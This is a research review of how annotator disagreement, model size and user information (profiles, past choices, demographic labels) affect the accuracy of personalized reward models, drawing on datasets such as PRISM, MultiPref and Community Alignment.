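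Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested existing reward models on pairs in which one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoided them. Each question came from a single user, so no pair had opposite labels. Larger models did not consistently do better. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than both the 1.8-billion and 20-billion ones in all three subject areas. The best model reached 75.9%, which is surprisingly high for a model with no information about the user. The researchers suggest that personal criteria partly overlap with what people generally want. Human raters had also scored the rejected answers somewhat lower for helpfulness, which could have helped the models identify them.

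### A missing experiment

A direct test would give reward models of several sizes the same pairs of answers with opposite labels from different people. A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, though one may exist. The two closest studies each cover only part of this test. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and the amount of label noise, using 300 comparisons per prompt. But all the labels come from one large reward model, so the noise does not represent people with different tastes. *PrefMoE* (2026) increases the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. A reward model with a single shared encoder got much worse as the annotators became more diverse. But the tasks involved simulated control rather than conversation, and the experiment did not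 vary the size of the network.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 people's judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, ten pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. This is too little data to train a large reward model, but it would be enough to test several sizes. If 15 of the 25 people prefer one answer and 10 prefer the other, a model that isn't told whose choice it is predicting can match at most 60% of their choices, and its average loss can't be lower than 0.97 bits.

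Those limits follow from the votes alone. The minimum loss depends on how often people disagree about the same two answers and how evenly they split. Scale can only reduce the gap between a model's loss and that minimum, so the useful measurement would be that gap on the 500 pairs at each model size.

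## How much disagreement between users falls on the same input

Users' opposite preferences raise the lowest loss a model can reach only when they apply to the same prompt and the same answers. If Ana asked only about novels and Ben only about tax returns, a network could learn a different manner for each topic and satisfy both. In two datasets where several annotators judged each pair of answers, the annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% and 24% of the pairs. Some of these disagreements aren't conflicts between users, since people also choose differently when they are careless, can't tell what a prompt means, or want different things from day to day.

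### Four reasons for opposite votes

A slip is a choice that the annotator would take back, such as a wrong click or a missed error in a proof. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, distinguish such random mistakes from systematic disagreement, which comes from ambiguous instructions or an annotator's stable leanings. No model can predict slips, so they raise the lowest loss a model can reach, but they needn't harm any user. With enough labels, the model can still learn the answer that careful people prefer, which suits everyone. The remedy is more annotators or more careful ones, since a larger network or a profile of each user would do little about slips.

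Sometimes the prompt leaves out what the user wants. One user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself in character as robust and scalable, while another displayed a database command line and waited for input. Annotators could reasonably prefer either, but the user presumably had one of them in mind. A larger model may be better at guessing which one from the wording. If the wording supports both readings equally, the model can answer both or ask which one the user meant. Asking works even when the model knows nothing about the user. A user profile is less reliable, because the same programmer may want a joke at one time and a simulated terminal at another.

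One person's preferences can also change. Ana might prefer the gentle reply only after a bad week, so the model can't predict her choice from her name alone. Asking what she wants today could help, and a larger model might detect her mood if it shows in her prompt. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that the qualities people called important in a survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. They caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this.

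Ana and Ben's disagreement is stable if each would vote the same way next month. A larger network can't satisfy both of them without information that tells them apart, but conditioning the model on the user can. Asking a question such as "short or detailed?" can also work, though the assistant has to ask again in every conversation unless it remembers the answer.

Counting split votes doesn't separate these sources of disagreement. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer in every pair, but each annotator picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time. Four annotators will then split on 34% of pairs. They would split just as often if they made no mistakes but one user in ten held a firm minority view on every pair. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again, or test whether an annotator's other choices help predict their choice on a given pair.

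### What annotators disagreed about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagreed in two datasets made up largely of real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators from a pool of 189 judged each pair, either declaring a tie or choosing an answer and marking the preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000. These annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the paper counts a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

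A pair counted as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, there was a significant preference on each side, which mistakes are less likely to explain. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a developer who trained on it would have seen less conflict than the annotators expressed.

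The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
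| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The most common cause was the one that divides Ana and Ben. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes, and the small share of errors supports this. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split vote, even if one annotator clicked the wrong button. A plausible reason for one vote also doesn't show that the annotator would choose the shorter answer next time.

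Better models could remove some of these disagreements. Correct answers would end disagreements over how much an error matters, and a direct answer followed by optional detail might settle some disputes over length. The figures also depend on which prompts the researchers collected. Disputes over safety and kinds of refusal were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but absent from the HelpSteer2 examples.

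The MultiPref figure allows a rough estimate of an unconditioned model's unavoidable errors. If four annotators split three to one, the best single guess misses a quarter of their votes, and if they split evenly, it misses half. With 39% of pairs divided, the unavoidable errors would be between 10% and 20% of votes. The 39% excludes pairs with only slight preferences on each side, and including them would raise this range. The reward models tested on MultiPref were wrong about 35% of the time, so disagreement may account for a large part of their errors, but probably not all.

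### How reward models score divided pairs

An ideal unconditioned model scores two answers equally when annotators are evenly split, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models often favour one answer about as strongly as they do when annotators agree. They trained models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. A model that accounted for the conflict would have scored the answers in that last group closer together.

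The researchers then checked whether a small gap could indicate that people disagree. They measured the probability that a pair on which annotators strongly disagree has a smaller gap than a pair on which they agree, where guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Choices predicted correctly | Divided pairs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, trained on majority votes | 66.3% | 45.8% |
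| 8 billion, trained on every vote | 64.8% | 43.8% |
| 27 billion, public model | 65.1% | 49.4% |
| 70 billion, public model | 63.8% | 40.0% |
| 8 billion, trained to predict a range of scores | 66.4% | 61.5% |

The two larger models predicted choices no better than the small ones, and neither could identify the pairs that divided people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the three small models were trained on MultiPref, while other developers trained the large ones on different data. But identifying those pairs doesn't require knowing who is asking, so the failure isn't part of the loss floor.

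Changing the training objective helped. The model in the table's last row gives each answer an average score and a variance, and it learns from the full spread of votes, including ties and strength of preference. An 8-billion-parameter network trained this way recognized divided pairs better than a conventionally trained 70-billion-parameter network, with no loss of accuracy. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and strength of preference, recognized 54.9% of divided pairs but predicted only 53.3% of choices correctly in this test.

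A model that recognizes that users disagree about two answers can at least ask the user which one they want, but automated evaluation may discourage such questions. Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, and the judge in this study picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. On underspecified prompts, it scored answers that covered several readings 8.5 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.9. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, the researchers found six underspecified prompts to which a model had responded with a question, and the question lost in five of them.

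### Whether different groups ask different things

PRISM gives some evidence about how often people with different tastes ask for the same things, because its participants chose their own topics. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In the first round of each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale, recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

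Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether a person's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity or religion predicted the topic. They found that 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

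This separation was limited, because people from different groups often asked nearly the same question. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw. One cluster contained versions of "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

PRISM probably contains more contested prompts than everyday use does. The researchers asked each participant to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and only two with no set topic. In those last two, people tended to talk about recipes, travel and popular culture, where disagreements are more likely to be about style than belief.

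Among PRISM's American participants, the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a model chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. However, not all of the remaining 55% reflects disagreement between people, because the conversations differed. One person could choose a different model each time because its answer was better on that occasion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sliding scale also added noise.

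### How the choice of answers hides disagreement

PRISM has one annotator for each prompt, so it can't show how a group would vote on the same answers. Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, was designed to address this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same four answers. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

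The researchers also surveyed nationally representative samples in the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. They prepared 60 everyday prompts and showed each person 20 of them. Everyone who saw a given prompt saw the same four answers, of which two represented opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a language model's default reply. Most of the opposing pairs contrasted either tradition and religion with secular reasoning, or economic and physical security with personal autonomy. For example, a traditional reply to someone grieving might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

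In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial proportion of people fell clearly on each side of both contrasts. These people disagreed about identical inputs, often with others from their own country, so knowing a user's country would resolve only part of the conflict.

Ordinary preference data can miss this disagreement because the candidate answers are too similar. If all the candidates are secular, for example, a religious and a secular annotator may vote for the same one, which hides the difference in their preferences. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Asking a model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

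Similar candidate responses also limit what a model can learn. In one experiment, GPT-4o made choices for simulated people who consistently preferred one set of values, and models were fine-tuned on those choices. With ordinary candidates, the tuned models expressed the preferred values little better than the originals, winning about half of their comparisons. With deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90%. Drawing ordinary candidates from 21 different models didn't help much, because those models tended towards the same values.

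The amount of conflict in a dataset therefore depends on the answers its developers collected as well as on the annotators. Community Alignment used varied candidate answers, so it should contain more disagreement about values than users would express if they saw only an assistant's usual replies. It is the better source for finding where people differ, but its rate of disagreement doesn't transfer directly to ordinary use.

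### Whether better models reduce this part of the error

Researchers have tried to separate disagreement from model error in labelling tasks, where annotators classify a text according to shared instructions. Assistant users judge an answer by what they want for themselves, so the size of the error floor that disagreement creates in a labelling task can't be applied to assistants. The methods still show how hard such a floor is to estimate.

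Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on four educational tasks, such as grading the grammar of sentences and rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four. They attributed most of the gain to fewer model-specific errors and found that errors due to the task itself changed by less than 1%. Those task-driven errors also stayed largely the same across different prompting methods.

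To estimate that part, they asked two graduate students to label some of the same items without seeing the established labels. If h is the share of items on which the students made a certain type of error and m is the model's share, the estimate is

task-driven error = m × h / (h + m)

The researchers apply the formula separately to near misses, where the label is off by one category, and to larger errors. They count the rest of the model's error as model-specific.

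The formula keeps the task-driven part fairly stable. Suppose the students are wrong on 20% of items and an older model on 40%. The formula attributes 13 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 27 to the model. For a newer model that is wrong on 20%, each part is 10 points. The model-specific part therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 20-point drop, whatever kinds of mistake the newer model stopped making. The task-driven part would be zero for a model that made no errors, so it isn't a minimum error rate for all models. The main results also use only 20 items per task, so a single changed label moves a student's error rate by five points, although samples of 30 and 40 items gave similar patterns.

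*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates a true error floor, which is the error rate of an ideal classifier that sees only the text. Its main dataset is GoEmotions, in which annotators labelled online comments with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each comment, the floor is the share of annotators who would choose something other than the most popular label. If 60% would choose anger, 30% sadness and 10% disgust, the ideal classifier answers "anger" and is wrong for the other 40% of annotators.

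GoEmotions has only 3.4 annotators per comment on average, and small panels tend to understate disagreement. In the anger example, three annotators would agree unanimously 24% of the time, making the comment appear unambiguous. Over many such panels, the estimated floor would average 29% instead of 40%. With ten annotators it would average about 38%, and this smaller error is one advantage of Community Alignment's larger panels.

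Labeling mistakes push the estimate the other way by making a clear comment look ambiguous. Inoshita uses annotators' records across many comments to estimate how often each one labels at random, then removes that noise. In a similar dataset on irony, the noise rate averaged about 26%. Removing it lowered the estimated floor from at least 20.6% to 13.9%, almost the same as for a dataset on offensive language. Much of the apparent disagreement about irony may therefore have been noise, although with so few annotators the method can't fully separate noise from the effect of small panels.

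The study also divides each comment's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the floor and the other to score the classifier, so that the same accidental votes don't influence both numbers. Even so, the share of a typical classifier's error that counted as irreducible ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible one, so Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate is faulty. The only claim that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible.

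A larger network made little difference in this study. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large had an error of 38.6%, compared with 38.2%, 38.8% and 41.9% for three smaller networks. GPT-4o-mini, which was given eight examples but not trained on the dataset, had an error of 52.6%. These results are consistent with a minimum error near 38%, but they could also mean that the trained classifiers shared a weakness that a much larger network trained on the same labels would overcome.

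## Whether telling the model who is asking removes the conflict

In the 70–30 split, telling the model which group a user belongs to raises its accuracy from 66% to 90%. Real assistants don't receive such a label. They have to infer what a person wants on a new question from clues, which may include a profile or a few dozen past choices. Conditioning on these clues lowers the loss floor only as far as they predict people's choices, and a model benefits only if it can interpret them. A larger network might interpret them better.

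### Two ways to describe a user

A developer can add a written description of the user to the model's input. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that reads some of a person's past choices and describes what they probably want from an answer to the current question. The model turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each candidate answer against them. It writes new criteria for every question because the same person may want short answers while driving and livelier ones in casual conversation. Training rewards the model for scoring the answer the person chose above the one they rejected, and for using criteria that match the person's stated preferences.

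A developer can also describe the user with numbers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's score for an answer as a weighted sum:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and i is the user. The φs are base reward functions, which one network computes for all users, and the λs are user i's weights on them. The difference between two answers' scores then goes into the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

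Suppose there are two base functions, one for brevity and one for gentleness. Ana's weights are 1.1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 1.1.

| Reply | Brevity | Gentleness | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Each user's favourite reply leads by 2.2 points, so each user picks their favourite 90% of the time. If the model used the users' average weights, 0.55 and 0.55, both replies would score 2.2, the same tie that an unconditioned model would reach.

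The method, which Shenfeld and colleagues call PReF, stores a few numbers per user, far fewer than a separate set of network parameters for each user would require. The network learns the base functions and the users' weights together, from data in which many people judge the same pairs, so nobody has to choose the functions in advance. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the functions learned from one dataset, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". For a new user, the functions stay fixed and the method estimates only the weights.

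### How much each person has to reveal

In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, a reward model trained on one person's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Few people would answer that many. PReF reached the same performance with about a twenty-fifth of the data, partly because it chooses its questions. It picks the pair of answers for which its prediction is most uncertain, given the user's earlier choices. If Ana has already picked several short answers over long ones, another question about length would add little, so the next pair should differ in something else. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

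The researchers also tried it on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each made 15 choices, and the system then revised GPT-4o's answers to suit each volunteer. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers did not revise the default answers, so part of the advantage may come from the rewriting and not from the fit to the person.

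Fifteen choices may reveal very little about a user if most are between answers that everyone ranks the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben would disagree on one pair in ten. A user who compares 15 random pairs then sees 1.5 of these pairs on average, and about a fifth of users see none. Choices on the other pairs can't show whether a user is more like Ana or Ben.

However much each person reveals, the base functions have to be learned from a sufficiently varied population. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), a method that uses weighted sums can learn efficiently only if the users' weights together cover every direction in which a change to the reward functions could change the best answer. For example, if everyone in the training data gives brevity and gentleness equal weight, their choices depend only on the sum of the two. The network can learn that sum but not the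 two separate functions, so it couldn't serve a new user like Ana, who cares only about brevity. Adding people like Ana and Ben to the data solves this, but a larger network trained on the original users would still lack the information.

The users need to differ only in respects that can change which answer is best. Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates has a bounded total loss, meaning the value users miss by not getting their best answer, however many requests it handles. When the condition fails, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of requests for every method in a broad class. The theorem assumes that the weighted sum describes people correctly and that each user's favourite answer beats the next best by some minimum margin. Real users are often nearly indifferent between two answers, so the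 result is more useful for deciding what the data must contain than for predicting performance.

### Larger models with a user signal

In some cases, larger models make better use of information about who is asking. Shenfeld and colleagues trained base reward functions of several sizes on a version of PRISM, and the accuracy of the resulting personal scores rose with both the size of the network and the amount of data. The gap in accuracy between sizes narrowed as the data grew, which suggests that a small network can learn the few functions that matter if it has enough data. Using more than about six functions brought little further benefit when each user supplied 40 answers. But GPT-4o made the choices in this dataset on the participants' behalf, after reading their profiles. The researchers did this to get many judgments of the same answers, with 50 simulated users for each of 2,262 prompts.

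Accuracy rises most clearly with model size on a task about writing style. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a sample of an author's writing and asked which of two other texts was closer to it in style. The table shows accuracy on news articles, on a mixture of emails and essays, and on kinds of writing absent from the training data.

| Model | News articles | Emails and essays | New kinds of writing |
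|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 77.6% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.3% | 79.3% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| PersRM-R1, 3 billion | 91.8% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| PersRM-R1, 7 billion | 93.8% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

The last two are Qwen2.5 models that the researchers trained to reason about style before scoring. The trained 3-billion-parameter model did better than an untrained model ten times its size, so training could replace a good deal of scale in this task. The larger untrained models also needed less evidence about the author. Two extra writing samples raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but by at most 0.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the Llama model had less room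 to improve.

These results are weaker evidence about users' preferences than they look. The first two columns together cover 334 pairs from five authors, and the third covers 439 pairs from three. Some of the wrong options were written by language models, including loosely related or off-topic texts, which a capable model might reject without understanding the author's style. Also, an author's style is visible in the sample itself, while Ana's past choices show what she liked about answers to other questions, and the model has to infer from them which answer she would prefer to this one.

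Personalized RewardBench, which found no consistent benefit from size without user information, also tests this harder inference. Ma and colleagues first measured the benefit of perfect information by giving Gemini 3 Flash the criteria that applied to each user. It picked the right answer in 98% to 99% of cases, compared with 72% to 76% without the criteria. The score is high partly because the same criteria had determined how the two answers differed. Still, it shows that suitable information about the user can remove almost all of the error when the preferences are known and the answers differ clearly on them.

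A profile of the user's earlier questions was much less useful. Adding it to the input made general reward models worse, because they had not been trained on such profiles. Ma and colleagues then trained five kinds of personalized reward model on Llama networks of 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested each in three subject areas. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of model kind and subject area at 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 of 15 at 3 billion.

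The larger network may have gained from the profile more often simply because it had more room to improve, so this result doesn't establish that larger models use profiles better. The smaller network was often more accurate without the profile. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, its accuracy without the profile was between 69% and 71%, compared with 58% to 61% for the larger network, and it stayed ahead when both received the profile. The comparison is also imperfect because, according to the paper's description of the training, two of the methods received some information about the user even in the condition without a profile.

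### Eight and seventy billion parameters

Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare size and user information more closely by testing many methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used the contested pairs that Ryan and colleagues had selected from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The first four rows of the table are for models that received instructions but no additional training, and the last three are for models that the researchers trained on preference data.

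| Method and user information | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, none | 56.4% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Untrained, demographic labels | – | – | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Untrained, past choices | 58.5% | 58.6% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| Untrained, inferred description and criteria | 62.2% | 65.5% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained, none | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
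| Trained, SynthesizeMe description | 69.8% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| Trained, P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Past choices helped the untrained models at both sizes, but they helped the larger one slightly less. An inferred description with criteria helped the larger model more, raising its accuracy by 8.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.6 on PRISM, compared with 5.8 and 6.3 for the smaller one. SynthesizeMe's descriptions also helped the larger model more. These differences between the two sizes are about as large as their standard errors or smaller, so they are weak evidence at most, though it makes sense that a more capable model would get more out of a written description.

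The trained model with no user information scored barely higher on PRISM at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. P-GenRM beat it by 2 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger. On Chatbot Arena, the model with no user information gained almost 4 points at the larger size, and P-GenRM's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3. So user information did not become reliably more or less valuable as the models grew. Training at 70 billion parameters adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited those models' scores.

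P-GenRM's lead doesn't come from user information alone, since it also writes out its reasoning before scoring and goes through several training stages that the simpler model lacks. A variant that scored answers using the preferences of eight similar users instead of the user's own gives better evidence that the information matters. Its accuracy at 8 billion parameters fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This drop overstates what the right history adds to a model that never had one, though, because a model trained to rely on a user's history will do worse when given someone else's.

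Extra computation for each request helped more than extra parameters. When the 8-billion-parameter version averaged sixteen evaluations based on the user and eight based on similar users, it reached 75.9% and 68.1%, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version's single evaluation. The model also seems to have worked for minorities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues sorted PRISM's users into 50 groups by inferred preferences, each with 18 to 930 test examples. Average accuracy was almost identical whether they weighted examples equally (65.3%) or groups equally (65.2%).

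Many methods that condition the model on the user do worse than no conditioning. Three earlier personalized methods scored between 57% and 60% in these tests, well below the trained model that was given no information about the user, and increasing the model size to 70 billion parameters did not close the gap. Kang likewise describes the published evidence for personalization as mixed.

### What demographic labels add

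Companies often know a user's age or country before they know anything about the user's taste, so such labels would be useful if they predicted people's choices. In tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, demographic labels raised accuracy on PRISM by 0.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.2 points at 70 billion. Each accuracy score had a standard error of more than half a point.

They also compared several kinds of information on a sample of 15% of the PRISM data, using OpenAI's o3 model as the judge. Accuracy was 62.4% without any information about the user and 63.3% with their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, location and a few other labels. A short statement of the user's values gave 63.2%, and the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave gave 64.2%. Combining those instructions with the user's ratings of what mattered to them and a description inferred from their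 history gave the best result, 66.2%. Users' stated preferences for an assistant were therefore somewhat more useful than their demographic details, though all these gains are small.

Even a label that correlates strongly with taste can be a poor guide to an individual. Suppose that half of all users are young and half are old, and that 60% of the young share Ana's taste while 60% of the old share Ben's. A survey would show a clear difference between the generations. But in contested comparisons, a model given only a user's age would predict 58% of choices correctly, compared with 50% without it and 90% if given the user's taste. Its minimum loss would be 0.98 bits with age, compared with 1 bit without it and 0.47 bits with taste.

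These averages could hide cases where a label matters a great deal. A person's religion may help predict which answer they want to "Does God exist?" but not which risotto recipe they prefer. If most of the test questions are like the one about risotto, the average gain will be small even though the label is informative for the question about God.

### A test that separates shared from personal preferences

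A personalized reward model can beat an ordinary one simply because it has learned something useful about everyone in the dataset. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method that separates this from real personalization. It uses a weighted sum, but splits each user's weights into a part that all users share and a personal deviation:

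weights of user u = shared weights + deviation of user u

In the example with two base functions, the shared weights would be 0.55 for brevity and 0.55 for gentleness. Ana's deviations would be +0.55 for brevity and −0.55 for gentleness, and Ben's would be the reverse. If the researchers set both users' deviations to zero after training, the model treats Ana and Ben identically. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much personalization contributed.

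The method was applied to real choices from PRISM and Community Alignment. The Community Alignment sample had 200 English-speaking users, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model's accuracy on it was 67%, three percentage points above the pretrained reward model it was built on. Setting every user's deviation from the shared weights to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the variation between training runs, so the entire improvement came from the shared weights. Users' own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another user picked at random, and the same was true on PRISM.

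The researchers ran several checks for a personal effect they might have missed. The training penalizes large deviations, so they varied the penalty and then removed it, but found no gain. They also found none among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250. Finally, they held back 60 users and fitted their deviations afterwards. With five comparisons per person, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.6% for the shared weights alone. With 50 comparisons, it was 66.1%, still no better than leaving the deviations out.

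A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on preferences they had planted. They created 60 artificial users with different tastes who judged the same answers. One set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of their choices, and personal weights predicted 91%. They then took the real answers from PRISM and replaced part of the preference signal with an artificial one that gave two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per person, about as few as PRISM provides, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

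They also found a reason to be careful with earlier successes, because they could not reproduce the accuracy reported for an existing method called LoRe. In LoRe's published code, the preferred answers appeared as ordinary text and the rejected ones had the brackets and quotation marks of a programming list, so a model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation. After the researchers corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

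### Why the personal weights added nothing

One possible explanation is that people's stable differences are small. If one comparison in ten were contested as in the 70–30 split, knowing every user's group would raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points. That gain would have been obvious in the Community Alignment results, where accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs. If only one in a hundred were contested this way, the gain would be 0.24 points and easy to miss. Annotators disagree far more often than that, but a fixed set of weights can't predict disagreements that come from mistakes or momentary preferences.

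The simulated version of PRISM fits this explanation. When GPT-4o chose on behalf of the participants, Shenfeld and colleagues found that personal weights improved predictions by 10–15% after fewer than ten answers. GPT-4o was given the person's profile for every choice, so it probably followed that profile more closely than the person would have. Personal weights did not improve predictions of the participants' own choices, although the two studies used different methods and different pairs of answers.

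A shortage of data could plausibly explain the lack of effect on PRISM, where each person supplied few comparisons. The planted preferences could be recovered from 15 comparisons, but they were strong and simple, with everyone at one of two opposite extremes. A real person with a dozen mild tastes would need to supply more comparisons. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, because even users with over 200 comparisons showed no effect.

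The method may also be too weak, because it works from fixed numerical summaries of the answers instead of reading them afresh for each user. The summaries come from a reward model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to judge general quality. If they don't preserve the difference between religious and secular advice, no choice of weights can recover it. The tests with planted tastes could not reveal this problem, because the researchers defined those tastes using the same summaries. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist in the data.

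P-GenRM's results give this last explanation some support, since a model that reads a person's history as text predicted PRISM choices a little better than an uninformed one. However, the advantage was about two points, on pairs selected for being hard to judge, and part of it probably came from better reasoning. Together, the results suggest that real users' lasting preferences are harder to recover than simulated ones and that a fixed set of weights captures them poorly, but they don't show that Ana and Ben want the same reply.

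Eldagla and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model throughout, so they did not test the effect of model size. A larger model might preserve distinctions that this one discards, and the personal weights would then start to matter. Testing this would be fairly cheap. They spent less than $15 on GPU time, and once the summaries exist, fitting the weights takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

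## Whether larger models work out who is asking without being told

Ana and Ben sent identical requests, but people who want different things often word their requests differently. Ana might write "Quit job, write novel: yes or no?", while Ben might describe three weeks of lying awake over the decision. A network that associates clipped wording with a preference for short verdicts can reply to each of them differently. A network too small to use the clue has to treat the two messages as the same request. Scale could therefore reduce interference indirectly, if larger networks are better at detecting such clues and fitting their answers to them.

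### What an imperfect clue is worth

Suppose that in the 70–30 split, a request's wording points to the right group 80% of the time, whichever group the user belongs to. It then points to the majority in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of requests. About 90% of these do come from the majority, so the best prediction is that the user will choose *a* with probability 0.823. Of the 38% of requests that seem to come from the minority, only 63% really do, and the best prediction is 0.395. The loss floor is the average uncertainty over the two cases:

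0.62 × H(0.823) + 0.38 × H(0.395) = 0.62 × 0.674 + 0.38 × 0.968 ≈ 0.786 bits

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a choice that goes one way with probability p. The floor is 0.925 bits without the clue and 0.469 bits with perfect knowledge of the group. The clue removes about 30% of this difference and raises accuracy from 66% to 74%.

Strictly speaking, a larger network doesn't lower this floor. The clue was always in the text, so the floor for the full wording was 0.786 bits from the start. A network that can't detect the clue can do no better than 0.925 bits. A small network that stays near 0.925 lacks capacity, even though its errors look as if they came from contradictory targets.

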